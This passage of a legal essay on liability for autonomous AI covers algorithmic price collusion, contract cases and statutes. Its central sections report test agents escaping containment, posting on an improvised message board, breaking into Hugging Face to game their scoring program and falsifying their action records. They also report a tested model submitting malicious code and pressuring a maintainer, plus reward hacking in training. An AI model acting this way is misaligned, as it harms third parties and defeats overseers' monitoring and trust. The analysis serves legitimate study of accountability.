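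The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version told the model not to do anything that undermined profitability. The other reminded it that lower prices usually increase sales volume. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. Neither version mentions cooperating with competitors, and a shop owner could easily write either.

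GPT-4 wrote down its plans, and some of them mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether these plans affected its prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced the plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran it again. The model then charged substantially more, and it charged less when they inserted a plan to undercut the rival instead. In a 2026 revision, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

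### Why competition law struggles

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU bans anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of competing. Both require some contact or understanding between the rivals. A seller who watches a competitor's prices and independently decides not to start a price war breaks neither rule.

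Suppose two shops each buy a different pricing program and ask it to make a profit. The owners have never met. Fish and colleagues imagine that one owner, as a precaution, asks the language model whether it would ever collude, and they show ChatGPT answering that it would not. Prices rise anyway. The owners made no agreement, and the programs have no legal capacity to make one. Treating each program's acts as its owner's, as the tribunal in *Moffatt* did with the airline's chatbot, doesn't help much, because it establishes only that each owner charged a high price, which is lawful in itself.

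The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors take a similar approach to attribution. They state that a firm cannot avoid liability for illegal pricing by arguing that an algorithm set the price, because the algorithm is under the firm's control, as an employee would be. This rule applies only if the pricing is illegal in the first place.

In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Department of Justice, warned companies against pleading ignorance. Fish and colleagues quote him as saying that a company cannot have a serious compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. He added, "'The model did it' is not compliance." That is good advice, but a company that understood its program perfectly would still not have made an agreement with anyone.

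Legislators could drop the requirement of an agreement and ban certain programs instead, as the economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018. A court could hardly order a human seller to ignore competitors' prices, but it could order a seller to use a program that does not store them. Calvano and colleagues' results suggest that such an order might work for the programs they studied. It would not work for all programs, because other researchers, cited by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, got high prices from programs that could not punish price cuts.

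These programs are also hard to test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the high prices are a property of the pair of programs, not of either one alone. A regulator who tested one shop's program against an unfamiliar program might therefore see nearly competitive prices and approve it. The shop could not easily test the two programs together, because borrowing its rival's program would mean sharing the sort of information that rivals must keep to themselves under competition law.

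### Programs that share a supplier or data

The law is much easier to apply when competitors give the same supplier confidential information. RealPage, a Texas company, sold software that recommended rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage and a group of large landlords, alleging that the landlords supplied private rent data and that the software used it to align prices. A court could examine each landlord's decision to sign up with RealPage and hand over data, and the plaintiffs could try to prove that the landlords knew their rivals were doing the same.

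RealPage settled in November 2025, paying no damages and admitting no wrongdoing (Rico 2025, Associated Press). According to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), the company must stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents and stop training its models on data from active leases. ProPublica reported that it will also end the market surveys it used to gather such information. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the case against the property managers. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Two of the landlords, Greystar and LivCor, settled separately.

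Because RealPage settled, the court did not decide whether its software had been unlawful. The settlement's terms address shared data but not programs that learn to keep prices high, so they would not forbid a landlord's own program from reaching high rents by tracking advertised prices.

A California statute that took effect in January 2026 forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It defines such an algorithm as one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. New York passed a law in 2025 against software that coordinates rents among landlords. Neither law is aimed at two sellers whose separate programs each learn on their own to keep prices high.

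The leading EU case on shared software is *Eturas*, decided by the Court of Justice in 2016. Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system, and its administrator sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court held that a national court could presume that agencies which knew of the message and did not distance themselves from it had taken part in a concerted practice. That presumption could not apply to an agency that had never read the message. So even with a shared supplier, liability can depend on what each delegator knew. When separate programs learn alone, there is no such message for anyone to read and object to.

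### Whose knowledge counts

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute about contracts rather than competition, the Singapore Court of Appeal considered more directly whose knowledge counts when programs deal with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2, a trading firm, bought and sold through an automatic program. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written almost all of the program. It normally based its prices on other people's orders. In case there were too few orders, Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

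In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that supplied most of the orders on its exchange. The orders ran out over six days. The exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, some 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

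Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price. A mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew of it, or in some circumstances should have known. But no human on either side knew about these trades until they were over. The court therefore had to decide whose state of mind mattered, and at what point in time.

Four of the five judges asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or should have known when he wrote the fallback price that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to profit from that. They also considered anything that he or whoever ran the program learned before the trades. It would have been enough for him to foresee the type of mistake, much as negligence law requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm but not how it comes about. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the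 program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might occur. The majority also thought the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about the terms of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was easy, because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Lord Mance would have allowed the trades to be reversed, since this could still be done without harming anyone else. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them have not agreed to be bound by an obvious malfunction.

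The majority replied that the traders had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not bargained for a final chance to review each trade. This argument has some force between professional traders, who need to know that a completed trade will stand. But it is odd to let B2C2 keep a windfall because Boonen had not thought of it beforehand, when he recognised it as an error as soon as he saw it.

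### When the programmer did not choose the response

The majority's test works because Boonen typed in the price. The court could ask him why he chose 10, and he could explain. The court called his program "deterministic", meaning that the same input always produces the same output, and concluded from this that the program did only what its programmer had told it to.

Once Calvano and colleagues' programs have stopped learning and experimenting, they are deterministic in the court's sense, since the same pair of past prices always leads to the same next price. But no programmer chose those responses. The programmer wrote the formula for revising the table, and the programs filled it in through hundreds of thousands of periods of trial and error. If a court asked why the program responds to a price of 1.66 with 1.54, the programmer could only say that this is how the training turned out.

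A programmer who did not choose a program's response will rarely have known that it would exploit someone's mistake. Under the majority's test, a firm that uses a learning program could therefore keep windfalls that a firm with a hand-written program would have to give back. The majority quoted two scholars who had warned against giving automated traders this kind of immunity, and it designed its test partly to avoid that result. The trial judge had anticipated the difficulty and said that the law would have to develop, particularly for a computer that could be "said to have a mind of its own". Commenting on the trial decision, the law firm Kingsley Napley similarly said that the case might have been much harder if the computer had set its own price limits.

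A court could still apply parts of the test. It could ask what the programmer should have known, and after years of published experiments, a developer should know that pricing programs may settle on high prices. It could also ask what the operator learned while the program was running. This question matters more as the programmer's original intentions explain less of what the program does.

Lord Mance's approach works better for learning programs, because it doesn't require anyone to have had a relevant thought when the program was written. It suits a contract that a court can reverse, but it would be unfair as a test of criminal guilt, which requires a guilty mind at the time of the act. It also works only if any trader would notice the error. A price 250 times too high is obvious, but a customer who pays 1.78 instead of 1.47 has no reason to suspect anything, and neither does a reasonable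 trader who looks at the sale the next morning.

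## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. Hugging Face soon noticed the harm. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible.

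The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure what the models could do without them. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no access to the internet.

OpenAI later gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95 per cent were copies of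 a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for the answers, but by METR's account they had already worked out how to produce those. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and they believed that the scoring program would check the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. OpenAI had set a limit on the means, and the agents' wish to hide that they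 had broken it became a reason for the attack.

### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August.

| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, agents stuck on tasks they could not complete began leaving notes for one another in an internal software service | No reported reaction |
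| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking the hacking test gained administrator control of the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test and the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
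| 4–7 July | Heavy use by the agents made the service crash | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down, closed the flaw and told the service's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents built a new message board, got back onto the internet and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | No reported reaction |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
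| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems | A new alert led investigators to the agents. OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and announced its role |

A team knew about the message board in May, and so did the responders on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the crash a week later were unaware of it, or at least of what it meant.

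The responders closed the route that the agents had used, which is a sensible response to a fixed plan of attack. But these agents were searching for any route that worked, and they found another within about a day of the restart.

After the attack, OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded models for using methods nobody intended. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it, but the agent got hold of the original, copied it and earned the reward. This kind of probing for ways around the task became more common over one training run that contributed to the research model.

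Almost everything known about the humans comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and looked mainly at 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the events in training, the quality of the safeguards and the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, although they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. METR is open about these limits, and its account of what the agents did is still much better than OpenAI's alone would have been. Neither OpenAI nor any independent source has explained why on-call staff let the test run on 27 June. The staff may have misjudged the danger because they thought the agents had no way out, but it would be considerably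 worse if they saw the danger and wanted the results anyway.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident and warned that it might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena later that month, Axios reported. Members of a US Senate subcommittee also sent letters to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

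Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and brings the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and doesn't ask for damages. Hugging Face is not a party, and LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

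California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning roughly that it endangers the public. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation and the return of money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

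By early December 2026, neither case had gone to trial, and OpenAI had announced no settlement. Florida, which first sued OpenAI in June, before the break-in, has asked a court to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology further.

Both suits are mostly about preventing future attacks, whereas the rules on unforeseen means developed from claims by people who had already suffered a loss. This makes the suits unusual tests of those rules.

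### A foreseeable harm that came in an unexpected way

Hugging Face may never sue OpenAI for the cost of the break-in, as its chief executive has said he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. If it did sue in negligence, it would have to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm, and that part looks easy. OpenAI had told agents to break into software, and it put them in a closed environment to keep them from reaching anything else. Its technical report lists unauthorised network activity among the risks that the environment was meant to control. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how dangerous OpenAI knew the models were.

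OpenAI could reply that nobody would have predicted an attack like this one, and cite one of the investigators. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote afterwards that she had been very wrong about five things when she started, even though OpenAI had by then admitted that its models were responsible. She had expected a few agents, not hundreds. She had thought the reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled. She had assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers. She was surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and that they worked so hard to falsify the records of their actions. If a specialist could be this wrong even after the attack, it seems unfair to expect a company to have foreseen it.

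But Cotra was surprised by how the attack came about and how large it was. Under *Hughes*, the paraffin lamp case, an unexpected kind of teamwork would not excuse a break-in by agents set to practise break-ins. OpenAI also had information that Cotra lacked, since its staff had seen the message board twice before July.

Her list matters more to the question of whether OpenAI took reasonable care. A closed environment that would contain any single agent may fail against hundreds that share what they learn. A company that reasonably expected its agents to work alone might have built a reasonable environment that failed anyway. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have kept expecting its agents to work alone after 27 June.

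### Whether OpenAI took reasonable care

There is a respectable case that it did. Testing a model's hacking ability is itself a safety measure, because a developer needs to know what its model can do to choose the right safeguards for the public version. A test with every safeguard on would understate the model's ability. The agents got out through previously undiscovered flaws in a service written by another company. OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts, repaired the damage and warned the service's maker.

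The case against OpenAI rests on how it restarted and monitored the tests. By 7 July the responders had found an administrator-level takeover of an internal service and had cut back what agents could do with it. The tests resumed two days after the shutdown. The company also had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs, but not on these tests. It now says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

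The monitoring is more damaging to OpenAI than the disabled safeguards. OpenAI can explain why it turned off safeguards that block hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but reading an agent's reasoning doesn't make it any worse at the test. In the second *Wagon Mound* case, Lord Reid asked what the crew would have had to give up to avoid the risk. It seems OpenAI would have had to give up some computing power. However, it has since tuned its monitors to recognise exactly the behaviour that occurred, so whatever monitoring it was running in early July might have missed some of it.

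OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ by one word in how they describe the early signals. The technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response. The summary also mentions hindsight but says that they "should have", which comes close to conceding that the response was not good enough. The qualification about hindsight is fair, because people who know how events turned out tend to find the early signs clearer than they were, and a security team sees plenty of alerts that come to nothing. It is a decent defence of the decision on 27 June, but a weaker one of the restart in July, when the people in charge had an actual takeover to consider.

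California says that the problem goes beyond one incident and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. LASST's complaint lists other attacks, including one in May on RubyGems, a library of shared software, but these came to light only after July. These attacks are good evidence that the danger continues, but they show what OpenAI should have known in June only if someone there knew about them by then.

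OpenAI's reply about other labs is evidence both for and against it. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, so OpenAI's precautions may have been normal for the industry. But courts can find a normal practice careless, and it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable if every lab runs into it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents only after the attack on Hugging Face, so those incidents are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have expected in June.

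Even with a strong negligence case, Hugging Face might not recover all its losses, because American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine fits these facts closely, and would let a jury hear the case without first working out how 700 agents came to attack.

### OpenAI's staff and OpenAI's agents

If the on-call staff or the people who approved the restart were careless, OpenAI is liable for their carelessness. They were doing the work it employed them to do, on its premises and for its benefit, and nothing about their decisions suggests they were pursuing purposes of their own. Hugging Face would not have to show which of them made the mistake.

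The agents are harder to classify. If OpenAI had hired 700 human security testers for an exercise and they had broken into Hugging Face to improve their scores, OpenAI would almost certainly be liable under Judge Friendly's approach, since break-ins are a characteristic risk of a business that sets people to practise them. The result under the purpose test is less predictable. The testers would have been trying to do well at the task OpenAI gave them, but their cheating would have ruined the accurate measurement OpenAI wanted. Some of the agents had also stopped working on their own tasks and were helping the group, which looks a little more like a frolic.

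The difficulty of the tasks supports Friendly's view. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. A sales manager who sets impossible quotas should expect some staff to cheat. OpenAI says it did not intend to give impossible tasks in training, and it is now training its models to recognise such tasks and stop.

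None of this makes OpenAI vicariously liable under current law, because AI agents are not employees and cannot commit a legal wrong. In its complaint, LASST avoids this problem by asserting that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and citing a California statute that bars defendants from using an AI's independence as a defense.

### Misjudgement or wilful blindness

LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

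On the published facts, it looks unlikely that OpenAI had actual knowledge that its agents were the attackers. The day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI wrote to ask whether its own data was safe. It would hardly have asked if it had known, unless it was feigning ignorance, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

Wilful blindness under *Global-Tech* requires that someone at OpenAI thought it highly probable that the agents were getting into other people's computers, and took deliberate steps not to find out. The first condition is possible but unproven. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May knew that agents could get out, but that does not show it believed they were attacking anyone. People investigated each time an alarm went off in June and July, which counts against the second condition. Pentalpha hid from its lawyer that it had copied the fryer, whereas OpenAI's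 responders traced the alert to its source and then misjudged what they found, which is not wilful blindness even if the misjudgement was serious.

LASST's best evidence would be the lack of monitoring on the hacking tests. If someone had proposed monitoring them and a manager had refused because of what it might show, the case would start to resemble that of CarCo's chief executive and his faked emissions tests. OpenAI's explanation is that its monitoring had concentrated on coding agents and had not yet reached research work like this. Internal emails could settle which explanation is true, but California says that OpenAI has not handed over that kind of material. The state's complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney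 general.

LASST's argument is harder to make because the knowledge was scattered. One team knew about the message board in May and another group knew in June, but the leaders in July apparently did not. If their knowledge is combined, the company knew a great deal, although no single person did. Failing to pass on a warning because nobody had said whom to tell is also different from, and more common than, the culpable concealment Sarch has in mind.

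The same defence will be weaker next time, because anyone at OpenAI who sees agents leaving each other notes during a hacking test and chooses not to investigate will have read two reports about what that can lead to.

### Why a prosecutor would struggle

An American prosecutor would probably turn to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could face liability under the Act for a break-in by an autonomous agent.

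Convicting anyone of the break-in would be difficult. The usual offence requires someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. In OpenAI's summary, one agent reasons that it is attacking a third party and that "This is arguably unauthorized." That would be strong evidence against a human hacker, but an agent can't be guilty of a crime, and nobody at OpenAI was reading its reasoning. The innocent agent rule, under which Catherine Michael was convicted, doesn't apply either, because OpenAI's staff wanted their agents to break into practice targets, which is lawful.

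Recklessness would be easier to argue, particularly over the restart, but it isn't enough for an offence that requires intentional access. A legislature could create an offence of running dangerous tests without proper containment. Without one, it may well be that no one is criminally liable for the break-in.

### Who deserves the blame

A conviction is unlikely. But the case differs from the hardest version of Sparrow's robot case, in which an army had tested its weapon thoroughly and nobody had been careless, because OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet without permission in May. Several people made decisions that contributed to the attack, and it is hard to work out how much blame each of them deserves.

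It seems unfair to blame the on-call staff, although they are the easiest to blame because their decision can be traced to a specific time. They saw odd behaviour inside what they took to be a closed network and had to decide quickly whether to stop an important test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who may stop or restart a run, which suggests that the staff did not have clear rules in June. The people who should have written those rules had more time to think, as did whoever decided to resume the tests and whoever did not apply the monitors to them.

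Philosophers who trace blame to an earlier choice would go further back, to the training. Its designers did not know at the time that it was increasingly rewarding this kind of behaviour. But OpenAI had published work on reward hacking a decade earlier, so they knew that training can reward the wrong thing, and the company found the pattern once it looked. Like young Jeff, they could have foreseen this type of trouble, though not the break-in at Hugging Face specifically. In their defence, OpenAI says that it had caught and fixed the great majority of such cases. Reward hacking is also difficult to distinguish from good problem-solving, because developers often want a model to find unexpected shortcuts.

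METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway, so some readers will want to blame them. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part. A few refused, and one wrote that the others were doing something "clearly unethical". These refusals give some reason to think the rest could have responded differently. But Sparrow's condition for blame was that people could punish the machine. OpenAI shut the research model down and locked it away to make sure it could not do this again, and it is hard to believe that this punished anything.

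OpenAI owes an explanation no matter who is to blame, and it has given a fuller one than most companies would. It described its mistakes publicly in some detail, wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", and gave outsiders more than a thousand unedited transcripts. But if California is right about the subpoenas, the company has been less open in answering investigators than in choosing for itself what to disclose.

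### When the tester did not build the model

OpenAI built the model, wrote its instructions, ran the test and decided when to restart it. In another incident that July, two organisations shared those roles. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute describes the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and says no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

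The institute was the delegator. It set the task and ran the model in an environment from which the model could reach strangers, so if that environment was set up carelessly, the institute was mainly at fault. Anthropic is in the position of a manufacturer. It would be at fault if it had trained the model carelessly, or if it knew of a tendency like this and failed to mention it.

When the developer and the tester are separate organizations, the knowledge needed to foresee an attack is also split between them. OpenAI held all the information that should have worried it, even if the right people never put it together. But an outside tester can't search a developer's training records for rewarded misconduct, and a developer may not know exactly what the tester's environment lets a model reach. Each can truthfully say that it lacked information the other had. That makes it harder to prove that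 either should have foreseen the attack, and a court would expect their precautions to include sharing what they know.

When the institute replayed the scenario, it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although its answers to separate questions often described attacking as harmful. A tester therefore can't rely on warning the model or asking it beforehand how it would behave. This suggests that responsibility lies partly with the tester, who can cut the network connection, and partly with the developer, since only the developer can train a model whose actions match its answers. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their responses were also more likely to mention being tested, so a future tester should be careful about assuming that they would also attack less outside a test.

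Nobody could win a negligence case over this incident without showing an injury. If Zimmerman is right about luck, moral blame does not depend on one. Leaving internet access on was as careful or careless as it would have been if the malicious code had spread to thousands of users. The institute has a better purpose than a company testing its own product, because it tests models for the public's benefit and has nothing to sell. Under Porter's test, that would count in its favour, but the test would also take into account that the maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

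If the code had done damage, a contract between the institute and Anthropic might have settled which of them would pay. The maintainer would not have signed that contract and could have sued them both.

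## Statutes and bills on who answers for an AI agent

A man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The man hadn't asked it to hack anything, and its developer presumably hadn't foreseen that it would. In a negligence case, either could argue that no reasonable person would have expected the hack. Legislators in California, Brussels and Washington disagree about how much that argument should still help a defendant.

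### The gap in hacking law

An American who hacked a booking system to get into a class would probably be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but probably not if their AI agent did it without their knowledge. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites Justice Department guidance under which prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a charge under the Act as it stands.

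Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described the gap to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would make them read like an indictment containing a confession.

That shows how large the gap is, but the substitution would be hard to turn into a legal rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls such a test the "Fictive Approach" because the court has to imagine a human doing what the AI did. Agents can do things that a human could hardly do, so judges and jurors may have no useful comparison.

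The Act already mentions recklessness, and Cohen and colleagues think a company that disables safeguards and leaves a network connection open could fall under that clause. But the clause only covers reckless damage by someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so being reckless about the access itself is not enough.

One of the cases they rely on, *United States v. Morris* (1991), illustrates the difference. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program designed to spread quietly across the internet. It copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. The appeals court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, and the law did not require that he also intend the damage. The Australian did not intend any unauthorized access, and on the published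 facts neither did OpenAI's staff.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks this defence is getting weaker. The first company whose agents broke into someone else's systems could say it had not known they could do so. After the second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argues, a company that lets it happen again is acting knowingly. Repeated incidents do seem to show recklessness, but it is doubtful that they show knowledge. Prosecutors have to prove what the company knew about the specific access they charge, and a company can be sure that some agent will break in somewhere this year without knowing about any particular break-in.

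Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who favours strict liability, warned in October that an AI agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and that existing law might then hold nobody liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A careless developer or user can still lose a negligence case, so the gap Weil describes arises when everyone was careful or nobody can prove carelessness.

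The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress, "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable". On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the group did not say what would happen to developers that did not comply.

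Bessent's sentence describes something close to strict liability, which existing law mostly does not provide. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence, although nobody has settled what precautions are reasonable. If Calo is right, legislators would have to enact the rule the administration is relying on.

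### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Australian's defence that the agent hacked the system by itself would therefore fail in California, as would the same defence from the developer.

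However, the statute expressly preserves other defences, so a defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Lack of foresight therefore helps a defendant in California almost as much as before. A company cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent decided to do it, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to do it, and a competent lawyer can often rephrase the first argument as the second. The developer in Abungu's hospital example could still make the second argument.

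The statute stops a defendant from treating the agent as an independent wrongdoer whose free choice breaks the chain of causation, like the stranger who pours petrol on the flames in Hart and Honoré's forest fire example. It removes that defence but does not create a claim, so LASST, which cites the statute in its lawsuit against OpenAI, still has to establish the company's responsibility under some other rule.

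AB 316 also does not help divide responsibility between defendants. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote and published a personal attack on a software project's maintainer, who had rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom and had not read the post before it went out. If the maintainer sued in California, the operator could blame the developer for building an agent capable of this, and the developer could blame the operator for not supervising it.

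Yao wants courts to read the log of instructions and actions to find where the agent went beyond the task its user had authorised. In another of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. Heyneman had authorised it to approach people, so Yao considers it important whether the agent ever asked him to approve the payment. If it did not, much of the fault plausibly lies with whoever built an agent that could commit that much money without asking.

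This method suits a single user and a single agent. It will be less useful for an optimiser told only to raise profit, since almost any profitable act is arguably within the task.

Congress could also override AB 316. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a September draft that would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws. Whether AB 316 survived would depend on how Congress defined "state AI laws".

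### Defective products in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes lack of foresight a much weaker defense for a developer. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to apply to older products.

The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The maker of a product is strictly liable for harm caused by a defect in it. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

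Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts assessing this must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This applies directly to the lift manufacturer in Matthias's example, who could not have predicted what the lift would learn.

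Several rules make proof easier:

- If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

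The maker can rebut each presumption, but the family of Abungu's heart patient would no longer need to work out why the scheduling agent kept postponing the operation. They could argue instead that a scheduler that puts urgent patients behind less urgent ones is not as safe as people may expect.

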